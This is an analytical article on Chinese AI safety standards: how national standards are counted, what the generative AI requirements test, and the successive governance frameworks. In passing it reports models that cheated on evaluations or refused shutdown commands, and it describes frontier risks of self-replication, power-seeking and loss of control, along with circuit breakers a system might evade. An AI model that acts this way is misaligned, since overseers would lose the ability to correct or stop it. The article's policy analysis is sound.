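# The growth of AI safety standards and frontier AI safety research in China

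## The claim of rapid growth, and the terms and bodies behind it

China's rules for artificial intelligence range from binding regulations to nominally voluntary technical standards. Its universities, companies and state laboratories also publish research on making AI systems safe. Both the rules and the research have grown quickly since about 2023. The most quoted figures for this growth come from the 2025 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, a recurring survey by Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. That edition covers May 2024 to June 2025. According to ZDNet Korea's summary in August 2025, China issued as many national AI standards in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years, and Chinese institutions went from publishing an average of 11 papers a month on frontier AI safety to 26 within a year. Concordia AI released a newer edition in July 2026, but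 people still usually cite these two figures.

People cite the two figures because they bear on an American debate about whether to regulate AI. One argument is that if China does not care about safety, American regulation merely slows down one side of a race, and the safer course is to stay ahead. Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, uses the two figures to dispute that premise in a 2025 op-ed for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He adds that Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that the national emergency plan now lists AI safety beside pandemics, and that regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. Tse writes that China issued "more" national standards in six months than in the previous three years combined, while ZDNet Korea says it issued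 the same number. The rise is steep either way, but it rebuts the American argument only if the standards and papers concern the dangers that the American side has in mind and somebody in China acts on them.

### What "frontier AI safety" and *anquan* cover

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, follows the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit in defining frontier AI. The term covers both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as some models for bioengineering. That year the group counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier AI but not the older GPT-3, and it treated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a low-risk narrow system. The threshold has to move as models improve. Frontier AI safety is work on the severe risks of these systems, chiefly their misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of control,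 in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

Concordia AI excludes autonomous weapons because it covers only non-military risks. It also excludes the protection of model weights, data and computing facilities, which it classes as security. English speakers in the field usually make the same distinction, using "safety" for harm that an AI system may do through accident or misuse and "security" for attacks on the system itself. Even in English the two categories overlap, and Concordia AI includes some topics that belong to both, such as the robustness of models against inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead them.

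The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the phrase 人工智能安全 can mean AI safety, AI security or both. When the context does not make clear which is meant, Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security". When the party's Central Committee called for AI oversight systems in July 2024, the official English text used "safety", but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year pointed out that translations of some earlier documents had used "security". Both translations appear on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), where *anquan* is "Safety" in the framework's name and part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it.

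In official use, the word also covers the security of the state and its ideology. The new framework includes a principle on preventing loss of control, which would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean analysis from September 2026, the framework also covers illegal information that threatens the nation's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and the interruption of supply chains by other countries' export controls. TC260 classifies these supply chain interruptions as an inherent safety risk of AI.

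One standard shows how this affects the count. On 25 April 2025, within the half-year covered by the headline figure, China's standards administration issued a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, it lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is the violation of "core socialist values", the party-state's official creed. The others include discrimination and the infringement of people's rights, which regulators anywhere might list. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process had helped to write. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. Georgetown University's Center for Security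 and Emerging Technology (CSET) judges in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the 2024 draft addressed some cybersecurity concerns but aimed primarily at content the party finds objectionable. CSET still includes the document in its collection of AI safety standards, and properly so.

An early preparatory document for this standard mentioned the frontier risks of deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI reports that the drafters removed the passage from the draft national standard and did not put it back. The standard therefore adds to the number of Chinese AI safety standards, but not to the number that address frontier AI.

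Analysts disagree about how far to generalise from such cases. Colville thinks Western observers see a convergence that does not exist. He disagrees with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that the ambiguous Chinese term has begun to absorb international worries about catastrophic risk. More recent evidence partly supports both views. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study by two research groups that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's generative AI standards. However, a senior official of the Chinese internet regulator warned on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The word *anquan* in a document's title therefore reveals very little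 about its subject, which has to be determined from the text.

### From regulation to technical document

Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, sorts Chinese AI rules from the most binding to the least, starting with regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, has led the drafting of regulations on recommendation algorithms, on "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes, and on generative AI services. In April 2026 it and four other agencies issued another on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China has no general AI law, although several groups of legal scholars have written drafts for one.

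National standards have two main codes. GB marks a mandatory standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one, which companies may legally decline to follow. A less common code, GB/Z, marks guidance, such as a 2026 document on the identity of AI agents. The 2025 standard on generative AI services is recommended, as are the two on training data and data annotation that came out with it. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with many steps. The project has drawn attention because mandatory standards matter much more, and Tse told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

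Industry standards apply within one sector, usually under the ministry responsible for it. One in preparation covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Technical documents and practice guides rank below industry standards, and a standards committee issues them on its own authority. Committees can produce these quickly. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026, TC260 soon had a draft guide to installing, configuring and removing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

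The AI Safety Governance Framework has even less force. It is a non-binding statement of risks and countermeasures that TC260 issued in 2024 and has revised every year since. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it may preview future technical standards and possibly regulations.

The same text can move through several of these categories. The requirements for generative AI services began as a preliminary draft in October 2023, became a TC260 technical document in February 2024, went out for comment as a draft national standard that May and reached final form in April 2025. A count of every document would therefore include four versions of what became one national standard. Standards can also be counted before their full text is available. CSET's translators note that the authorities published the final standard about two months after issuing it, and that by December 2025 the translators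 had found no public full text of either of its two companion standards.

The same case shows how a recommended standard can become binding in practice. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service must register with the CAC's algorithm registry, which requires a safety self-assessment. The regulation does not specify in technical detail what a good self-assessment contains. At the time of Ng's talk, companies largely relied on TC260's technical document for this, and they now use the national standard, which took effect in November 2025. They must also submit supporting material, including their lists of blocked keywords and the datasets they used for evaluation. No law converts the standard from recommended (GB/T) to mandatory (GB), but the regulator uses it when deciding on filings, so Concordia AI calls the three 2025 standards de facto requirements.

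CSET doubts that every company rushing to release new models will follow the standards, and Concordia AI does not see how anyone could enforce them for models that run on a user's own device. Ng observes that regulators could still use the existing self-assessment for other purposes. If they came to worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, they could ask companies to test for that without a new law.

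### The bodies that write, test and count

**TC260**, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and writes most of China's standards on AI safety and security. In March 2026 it set up WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. Before that, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies did most of this work.

**SC42** is the national committee for AI standards in general and mirrors the international committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its remit covers basic technology, products and applications as well as risk management and trustworthiness, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), written for European standards bodies. The first of the two headline figures is for national AI standards, so it may include standards that don't concern safety.

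**CAICT**, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that CAICT is involved in standards, company safety pledges and model testing.

**Shanghai AI Lab** is a state-backed laboratory that builds and evaluates models and publishes a good deal of China's safety research.

**CnAISDA**, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025. A second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name uses "research network" instead of "association" and puts "development" before "safety".

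**Concordia AI** describes itself as a social enterprise. It publishes reports and a newsletter, runs its own risk evaluations of models, and publicly argues for cooperation between China and the West.

These bodies overlap a good deal. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9, and one of its vice-chairs comes from CAICT. In 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab jointly published a framework for managing frontier risks. Concordia AI, which counts China's safety papers, is therefore a partner of one of the institutions that write them, and its chief executive uses the totals to make a political case. That is a reason to check the figures, and Concordia AI has made checking easier by publishing its method and its list of papers for 2023 and 2024. It has also reported awkward findings, and its newsletter is the source of much of what is known about the absence of frontier risks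 from the 2025 standards.

### Documents, resources and behaviour

Both headline figures count documents, not the resources behind them (researchers, money, computing power, safety staff inside companies) or the behaviour of companies and the models they release. Each of these can change without the others. A committee can finish a standard that no inspector applies, and a university group can publish thirty papers without any developer changing a product. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. Yet when Concordia AI examined 13 leading developers for its 2025 report, it found that three had published concrete safety results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled an earlier set of promises, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, though compliance elsewhere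 was also patchy. Counting documents can also understate safety work, since a company may test its models carefully and publish nothing about it.

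## Counting national AI standards

Speakers at a standards conference in Beijing on 8 July 2025 gave three different totals for the AI standards that China had published: 27, 43 and 83. A standard passes through several stages before it takes effect, and people who count standards often do not say which stage they mean or which kinds of document they include. Concordia AI's claim that China produced as many national AI standards in half a year as in the previous three years also depends on which stage and kinds of document are counted.

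### From project to entry into force

A national standard starts as a proposal. If the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) accepts the proposal, it becomes a numbered project. SAC approves projects in batches. One notice, *国家标准委关于下达2026年第五批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), opened 299 projects for recommended standards, 35 of which were revisions of existing standards. Another, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), opened 29 projects for mandatory standards, including the one on agent safety. In the second notice, SAC also told the bodies in charge to organise the drafting, collect comments and carry out a technical review.

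SAC and its parent body, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), then approve the text and announce it. A code that ends in the year, such as GB/T 46347-2025, replaces the project number. The full text may appear some weeks later, and the standard usually takes effect after that.

GB/T 46347-2025, a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, has a project number dating from 2023. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which runs SC42's secretariat, still listed it as a project in its July 2025 *National AI Standardization Work Report*. The standard was published that October, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards. But SESEC's July report shows that the responsible working group already listed it among its published standards.

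A single standard can also fall into three different reporting periods. The requirements for generative AI services belong to 2024 in a count of public drafts, to the first half of 2025 in a count of issued standards, and to the second half of 2025 in a count of standards in force. SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) gives 1 November as the date the requirements took effect.

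Guidance documents (GB/Z) take much less time to draft than standards, according to SESEC. In July 2025 a group of 15 technical committees was working on three guidance documents, all about AI models for industry, and planned to finish within nine months. Participants nevertheless asked for changes to the drafts' names, key definitions, scope and structure.

The stage of development at which standards are counted matters especially for safety standards, because the same list could reasonably be cited for 3 standards or for 21. In July 2025, CESI described "developing 21 national standards for safety/governance". SAC had issued three of these, the generative AI standards of April. Another four were recommended standards with project numbers, three were guidance documents in preparation, and the remaining eleven were only proposals.

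### Three totals from one conference

The National AI Standardization General Group, which has coordinated the field since 2018, reported the lowest of the three July totals. SESEC published the group's figures alongside those from SC42's working groups. The highest total came from SESEC's longer account of the SC42 plenary.

| Count in July 2025 | Published | Not yet published |
|---|---|---|
| General Group, national standards | 27 | 20 in development, 3 in preliminary research |
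| SC42 working groups, all their standards | 43 | 87 in development |
| SC42 plenary, national standards | 83 | no figure |

The working groups' total of 43 probably includes association standards, which industry bodies issue themselves, because several groups list these alongside national standards. Adding up the groups' lists could also count some items twice. A project on training models across different makes of AI chip appears under both the chip and computing groups, and one on evaluating the alignment of language models also appears under two groups.

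The figure of 83 is harder to explain. SESEC called these standards "published" in July and September, but in December it described the same 83 as "identified" for the national system, together with 197 sector standards. The General Group's sector figures for July were 25 published, 127 in development and 45 in preliminary research, which add up to 197. The sector total therefore covers every stage, and the national figure of 83 probably does too. But the General Group's national figures add up to only 50, which leaves 33 items unexplained.

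SESEC's December report gives a national total of 136 standards, up from 83 in July. An increase of 53 in six months would be remarkable even for planned standards. But SESEC also counted 53 published sector standards in July, so the December total may be the sum of the July national and sector figures. It is therefore not a safe basis for a claim about growth.

### A series by year

Counting standards by name avoids some of these problems. The table below counts national documents from SC42 and TC260 by the year in their codes, and counts each part of a series separately. It combines the lists in SESEC's September 2025 slides with its July and December reports, and adds two series released in 2026.

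| Year | SC42 | TC260 | Total | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none listed | none listed | none listed | |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 3 | recommended |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 3 | recommended |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | 4 | recommended |
| 2025, to early July | 9 | 4 | 13 | 12 recommended, 1 mandatory |
| 2025, remainder | 1 | 1 | 2 | recommended |
| 2026, to end of June | at least 16 | none listed | at least 16 | guidance |

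These are minimum figures. SESEC's slides omit a standard on knowledge graphs that its July report includes, and the table leaves out AI standards from other committees, so the blank for 2021 does not mean that China issued none. Coverage is also thinner after September 2025. The table contains 23 documents up to early July 2025, close to the General Group's official count of 27.

The sources conflict on two dates. SESEC's slides date a standard on testing AI servers to 2024, while its July report dates it to 2025. The table follows the slides. SESEC's December report says that a three-part standard on large models came out on 29 December 2025. That must be a mistake, because the market regulator had already announced the standard by 28 March, according to a Xinhua report in Ming Pao's *中國加快推進AI國家標準研製* (2025), and CESI's July report gives its final codes. Using the December date would move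 three documents out of the first half of 2025 and cut that period's total from 13 to 10.

### Testing "three years in half a year"

In ZDNet Korea's report, the claim covers national AI standards on all subjects in the first half of 2025. The comparison period appears to be 2022 to 2024.

If China issued as many standards in half a year as in three years, its annual rate was six times as high. The 2025 report covers the period up to June, but if the count of standards stopped at the end of May, the period was five months and the rate was 7.2 times as high. Either multiple can result from very few documents. If the General Group's 27 standards were all the national standards published by July 2025, two periods with equal counts could have had at most 13 each.

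The yearly series supports the claim, and even Tse's stronger version that the half-year produced more. It lists 13 documents for the first half of 2025 and 10 for the previous three years combined, so the annual rate was nearly eight times as high in 2025. But if each multi-part standard counts once, the 13 documents become 10 and the two periods are equal.

The definition of an AI standard matters even more. SESEC's slides separately list nine standards on automated driving from the committee for connected vehicles: one from 2022, seven from 2024 and one from 2025. With these included, the three earlier years have 18 documents and the first half of 2025 has 14, so the claim fails. Even on this wider definition, the annual rate of output in the first half of 2025 was between four and five times the earlier rate. Official announcements don't clarify which standards count as AI. Xinhua's *China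 releases national standards for emerging industries* (2025) reports that the market regulator released seven standards "covering AI, information technology and the Internet of Things" in July 2025, but its summary gives no separate figure for AI.

The claim is therefore reasonable for standards mainly about AI, as long as readers understand that it describes a rise from about three documents a year to about 13 in six months.

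### How many concern safety

Four of the 13 documents from the first half of 2025 clearly concern safety or security. These are the three generative AI standards and a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, all from TC260. A broader definition might add SC42's standard on evaluating deep-learning algorithms, which its trustworthy-AI group lists as its own. The broadest might also include the three-part standard on large models, because CESI describes the series as a way to check performance, safety and service quality together. The total therefore ranges from four to eight. The other five documents cover topics such as knowledge graphs, the scheduling of computing devices and common interfaces for different AI chips.

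Under the strict definition, the previous three years had only one safety standard, TC260's 2023 specification for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms. Safety standards thus grew faster than AI standards as a whole, from one in three years to four in six months. The annual rate rose 24-fold, but that multiple means little because the starting number is one.

None of the 13 standards has a title about frontier risks. The standard for generative AI services came closest, but its drafters removed the passage on such risks. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of Concordia AI's report, existing standards mostly address near-term risks such as harmful content, while loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks appear in the roadmaps of TC260 and other bodies. The best estimate for the half-year is four or five safety standards, none of them mainly about frontier AI safety.

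### Why output rose

In 2024, China's industry ministry and three other government bodies issued guidelines calling for more than 50 national and industry standards for AI by 2026 (Xinhua, *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026*, 2024). The guidelines also called for participating in more than 20 international standards and promoting standards in over 1,000 companies. In January 2025, CESI collected 187 suggestions for standards from companies and other organisations. In February and March, it met chipmakers, model developers and large state-owned firms to discuss what they needed.

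A target like this rewards publishing documents, regardless of their length or use. By July 2025 the General Group had reported 27 published national standards and 25 published sector standards, 52 in total, although some probably predate the guidelines. The target cannot have prompted the work on the generative AI standards, however. Their public drafts came out about a year before the final versions of April 2025, but the guidelines are dated 5 June 2024 and went online on 2 July, according to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). Officials may still have sped up existing projects to meet the target.

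Part of the rise reflects when older projects finished. Two of the standards published in the second half of 2025, one on risk management and one on the security of AI computing platforms, had project numbers from 2023. At least four other projects from 2023, on computing centres and on software that connects models to chips, were still unfinished in July 2025. A project can take more than two years, so a burst of publication may result more from decisions made in 2023 than from events in 2025. The three generative AI standards went through the process together, which added three to a single month's count.

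SC42 also expanded, creating 12 working groups in 2024, ten of them for applications in particular industries, and reaching 27 by mid-2025. New groups tend to want their own standards. CESI's list of standards for evaluating and using large models includes 19 guidance projects with 2025 numbers. Three are for the steel industry, two are for electric power, and others cover oil, ports, construction, road traffic, offices and homes.

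Other committees work in parallel with SC42, including TC260 and committees for data, chips, robots, vehicles, finance and steel. In late 2024 the industry ministry added its own AI committee, MIIT/TC01, with CAICT as its secretariat. SESEC points out that SC42 already existed by then. MIIT/TC01 writes sector standards, so its work can explain a rise in the total number of AI standards but not in the number of national standards.

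Committees may also hurry to be first. In December 2025, SC42's trustworthy-AI group discussed a national standard on managing the risks of generative AI. China was already leading work on an international document on the same subject, and engineers from Alibaba Cloud were helping write both. According to SESEC, many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard quickly, even before the international one was ready, to give China an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage.

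### One project, seven standards

In June 2026 SAMR released a seven-part series on how AI agents connect with one another. The parts cover general architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of agents' abilities, agent discovery, interaction between agents, and tool use. etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) called them seven national standards. Ma Aiping reported eight in *Science and Technology Daily*'s *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), but listed the same seven topics.

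The parts of GB/Z 185-2026 are all guidance documents under a single number. They add one to the national total in a count of series, seven or eight in a count of documents, and nothing in a count of only recommended and mandatory standards. Any of these rules is acceptable, but a comparison between two years is valid only if it uses the same rule for both.

The parts do have separate uses, and the series took a good deal of work. At the 2025 World AI Conference, CESI and more than 80 other organisations called for common agent protocols. SAC then gave each part its own project number. Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and others began pilot use in December, and in May 2026 three government agencies asked for the standards to be put into practice. The standards were released the following month, less than a year after the conference. SAMR expects companies to save on custom development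 by reusing the same components, and it wants a common system for identifying agents and tracing what they do.

The series could add to the count again. SAMR plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time and is speeding up work on further standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them. If an identity-code standard is reissued as mandatory, a cumulative count of issued standards will include much the same material twice.

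Seven documents would make up 14 percent of a target of 50. A slightly earlier project, which grades the intelligence of consumer devices, has nine parts: a reference framework, general requirements, and one part each for phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. The regulator approved it on 30 April 2026 in a batch of guidance documents, announced in SAMR's *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026). Although the project's documents are guidance, coded GB/Z 177-2026, China Review News Agency's *人工智能終端 迎來“體檢表”* (2026) also describes them as national standards. If guidance counts toward the official target, these two projects alone would supply almost a third of it.

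### Whether the pace held in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the two series alone supplied 16 documents, compared with 13 from all the listed projects in the first half of 2025, so the number of documents did not fall. But the 13 documents from 2025 were all mandatory or recommended standards and came from ten projects, while the 16 from 2026 were all guidance and came from two. This difference was partly to be expected, because SC42 had started dozens of guidance projects in 2025 and set short deadlines for some of them. The two series provide no evidence on whether the output of recommended standards, which generally take longer to write and carry more authority, also kept up.

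In August 2026 an industry ministry official told a press conference that China had "nearly 200 key standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The official did not explain what made a standard "key" or whether the total included sector standards and guidance. That number is far above the General Group's July 2025 count of 52 published national and sector standards, but well below SESEC's December count of 344 standards planned for the system.

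Safety standards appear to be developing more slowly. In July 2025, CESI listed two TC260 standards as proposals, one on classifying AI applications by security risk and one on assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is. By September, SESEC described both as under development. In April 2026 they were still among TC260's priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI.

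## What the standards require

The safety standards of early 2025 contain detailed tests, with sample sizes and pass marks, for a model's answers and training data, but none for the most serious risks, weapons and loss of control. So far, TC260 has addressed those risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary. A mandatory standard on AI agents, still at an early stage, may begin to change that.

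### Sorting the documents by risk

In the table below, "tested" means that a document sets a numerical pass mark, and "checked" means that an assessor must look for records or safeguards. "Advice" means that the document suggests countermeasures, and "named" means that it mentions the item without any of these.

| Document | Content and social stability | Data security | Cybersecurity | Misuse for weapons | Loss of control |
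|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document on generative AI, February 2024 | tested | checked | checked | named | named |
| National standard on generative AI, April 2025 | tested | checked | checked | none | none |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | procedures | procedures | procedures | none | none |
| Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | advice | advice | advice | advice | advice |
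| Mandatory agent standard, project approved July 2026 | not listed | planned | planned | not listed | planned in part |

The other three safety standards from early 2025 mostly belong in the first column. One requires companies to label AI-generated content. The other two apply the generative AI standard's 31 risks to the data used to train models. Concordia AI reports that the final standard on training data added checks for false statements in synthetic data, which is data generated by another model. The annotation standard, which covers the examples that people label to train a model, requires at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 in total, but the drafters cut the share of all annotations that must concern safety from 30 percent to 3 percent.

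The 2025 standard in the cybersecurity column protects AI systems from attackers, but a frontier safety researcher would worry at least as much about attackers who use AI. Chinese drafters have sometimes treated this second danger as a content problem. For example, the emergency response guidelines classify a model sharing hacking techniques as a content incident, along with other harmful or illegal information.

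### The sentence that disappeared

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document, addresses frontier risks in only one sentence. That sentence, in the general provisions, instructs providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and biological weapons. It uses the verb "shall", which marks a requirement in these documents.

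But no company had to show that it had complied with the sentence. The sentence was in chapter 4 of the document, and the safety assessment that a company submits when it registers a service covers only chapters 5 to 8. TC260 also set no test for it. A company could have ignored the sentence and still reported that it fully met the requirements.

The draft national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came less than three months later and omits the sentence. It replaces the general provisions with an overview of the problems that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The final version, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has no overview. Its introduction ties the standard to registration,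 testing and evaluation, and mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society.

Neither text explains the deletion. The drafters may have thought the risks too remote for a standard about services already on the market, or the sentence may not have suited the format. The clauses in the final standard come with an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, and it is hard to see how an assessor would judge whether a company had paid close attention to something. The drafters also cut clauses unrelated to frontier risks. The 2024 document and the draft both required providers to assess the supply chain for their chips, and the 2024 document also required anyone who built on another company's foundation model to use a registered one. Both clauses are missing from the requirements of the final standard.

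The deletion therefore removed no test, but it took away the clearest basis in this line of documents for a regulator to ask a company about deception or weapons. It also suggests that somebody considered such language and decided that a national standard did not need it, which points to less official concern than if the subject had never come up.

### How a company tests a model

The final standard puts its numbers in an appendix of assessment methods. A company has to check its training data first and then the model's answers.

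| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | random sample, no fixed size | no more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
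| Generated content, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Generated content, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The company draws these questions from banks it builds itself. The bank for generated content must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text or video. The two refusal banks must have at least 500 questions each. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It must update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

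The quotas give some idea of the drafters' priorities. Each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" needs at least 50 questions and 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 50 questions and 100 keywords. The remaining 14 risks, which include violations of privacy and copyright, need only 20 questions each and no keywords. The minimums total 1,130 questions, including 400 on core socialist values and 450 on discrimination. The company can distribute the other 870 of the 2,000 required questions as it likes.

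The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. Its answers must also pass the content test, so the standard pushes companies to build models that answer some political questions acceptably as well as refusing others.

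Outside the content tests, much of the standard would look familiar in Europe. Providers need consent to train on personal information, and an assessor checks at least 4,000 random items for personal data that people have not agreed to share. Users must be able to stop providers from training on what they type, and if the control is in a menu, it can be no more than four clicks from the main screen. For cybersecurity, providers must audit their code, monitor inputs for attacks, and train and run models in separate environments. They must also inspect models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Assessors check these safeguards mostly by reading records.

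Companies have a large role in both writing the standards and assessing their own compliance. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company could do the whole safety assessment in-house, provided that the people responsible for the company, the assessment and the assessment's legal part all signed the report. Many of the companies subject to the 2025 standard helped to write it. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Such involvement is common in standards work, and the engineers who build models probably know best what can be tested, but they also have an interest in tests that their models can pass.

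### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260 returned to frontier risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), about four months after the draft standard had dropped them. The framework is mainly for the private sector, and TC260 presented it as "essential technical guidance" (China Daily, 2024). It goes further than the deleted sentence, stating that a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control, cannot be ruled out (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026).

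Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in an AI's intelligence before it starts to gather resources. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website, which The Standard also cites, linked that principle to threats to human survival.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, consider version 2.0 of the framework a substantial advance. Its drafters acknowledge that training can give a model knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that terrorists might obtain this knowledge from it. They propose keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, they suggest that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and have circuit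 breakers or a "one-click" control for extreme situations. The framework also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, including how easily criminals could turn one into a malicious model.

The remedies are uneven. For open-weight models, the drafters propose only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which does not address criminals who deliberately retrain a sound model. A one-click control is of little use for a model running on thousands of computers that its developer doesn't own. The drafters also do not specify how to test whether a circuit breaker works on a system that is trying to avoid it.

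Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the CAC, with research institutes and companies, and kept the earlier structure of risks, technical countermeasures and governance measures. In version 1.0, the drafters could not rule out a future loss of control. The biggest change in 3.0 is that TC260 now describes related developments in the present. It writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The committee calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. It also writes that AI-assisted cyberattacks have become more automated and larger, enough that they may change the balance between attackers and defenders.

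The new version has separate risk categories for AI agents and robots. A long appendix explains how to manage agents, and OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves dangerous operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. The framework also includes a five-level risk scale and discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused shutdown commands. These additions are more practical for engineers than the scenarios in version 1.0.

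Some principles in the appendix on trustworthy AI, such as respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, sound like Chinese diplomacy towards the United States. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" of governance, in a passage that gives development and safety equal weight.

No version is legally binding or sets a pass mark. China's foreign ministry described 3.0 as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

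There is some evidence for this. Four months after releasing 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to put it into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that the plan included future standards on loss of control, alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) and guardrails (safeguards that block dangerous actions). Ten days after the release of 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. But the first standards from the plan to take effect were about labelling AI-generated content, and in early 2025 Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide to guardrails, which was meant to address loss of control.

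### Emergencies and the new working group

The emergency response guidelines came out on 22 September 2025, days after 2.0, but they do not mention loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), they cover three types of incident, involving harmful content, data and cyberattacks, and set four levels of severity. Companies determine the level from the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, while a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below.

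The procedures are sensible. Providers should set up response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters. They should contain any incident, suspending the service if necessary, and report significant ones to regulators. Concordia AI argues that all these procedures could later be used for frontier risks. The reporting channels could, since they work the same way in any emergency, but the response procedures are less suited to frontier risks because suspending a service requires the company to still control it.

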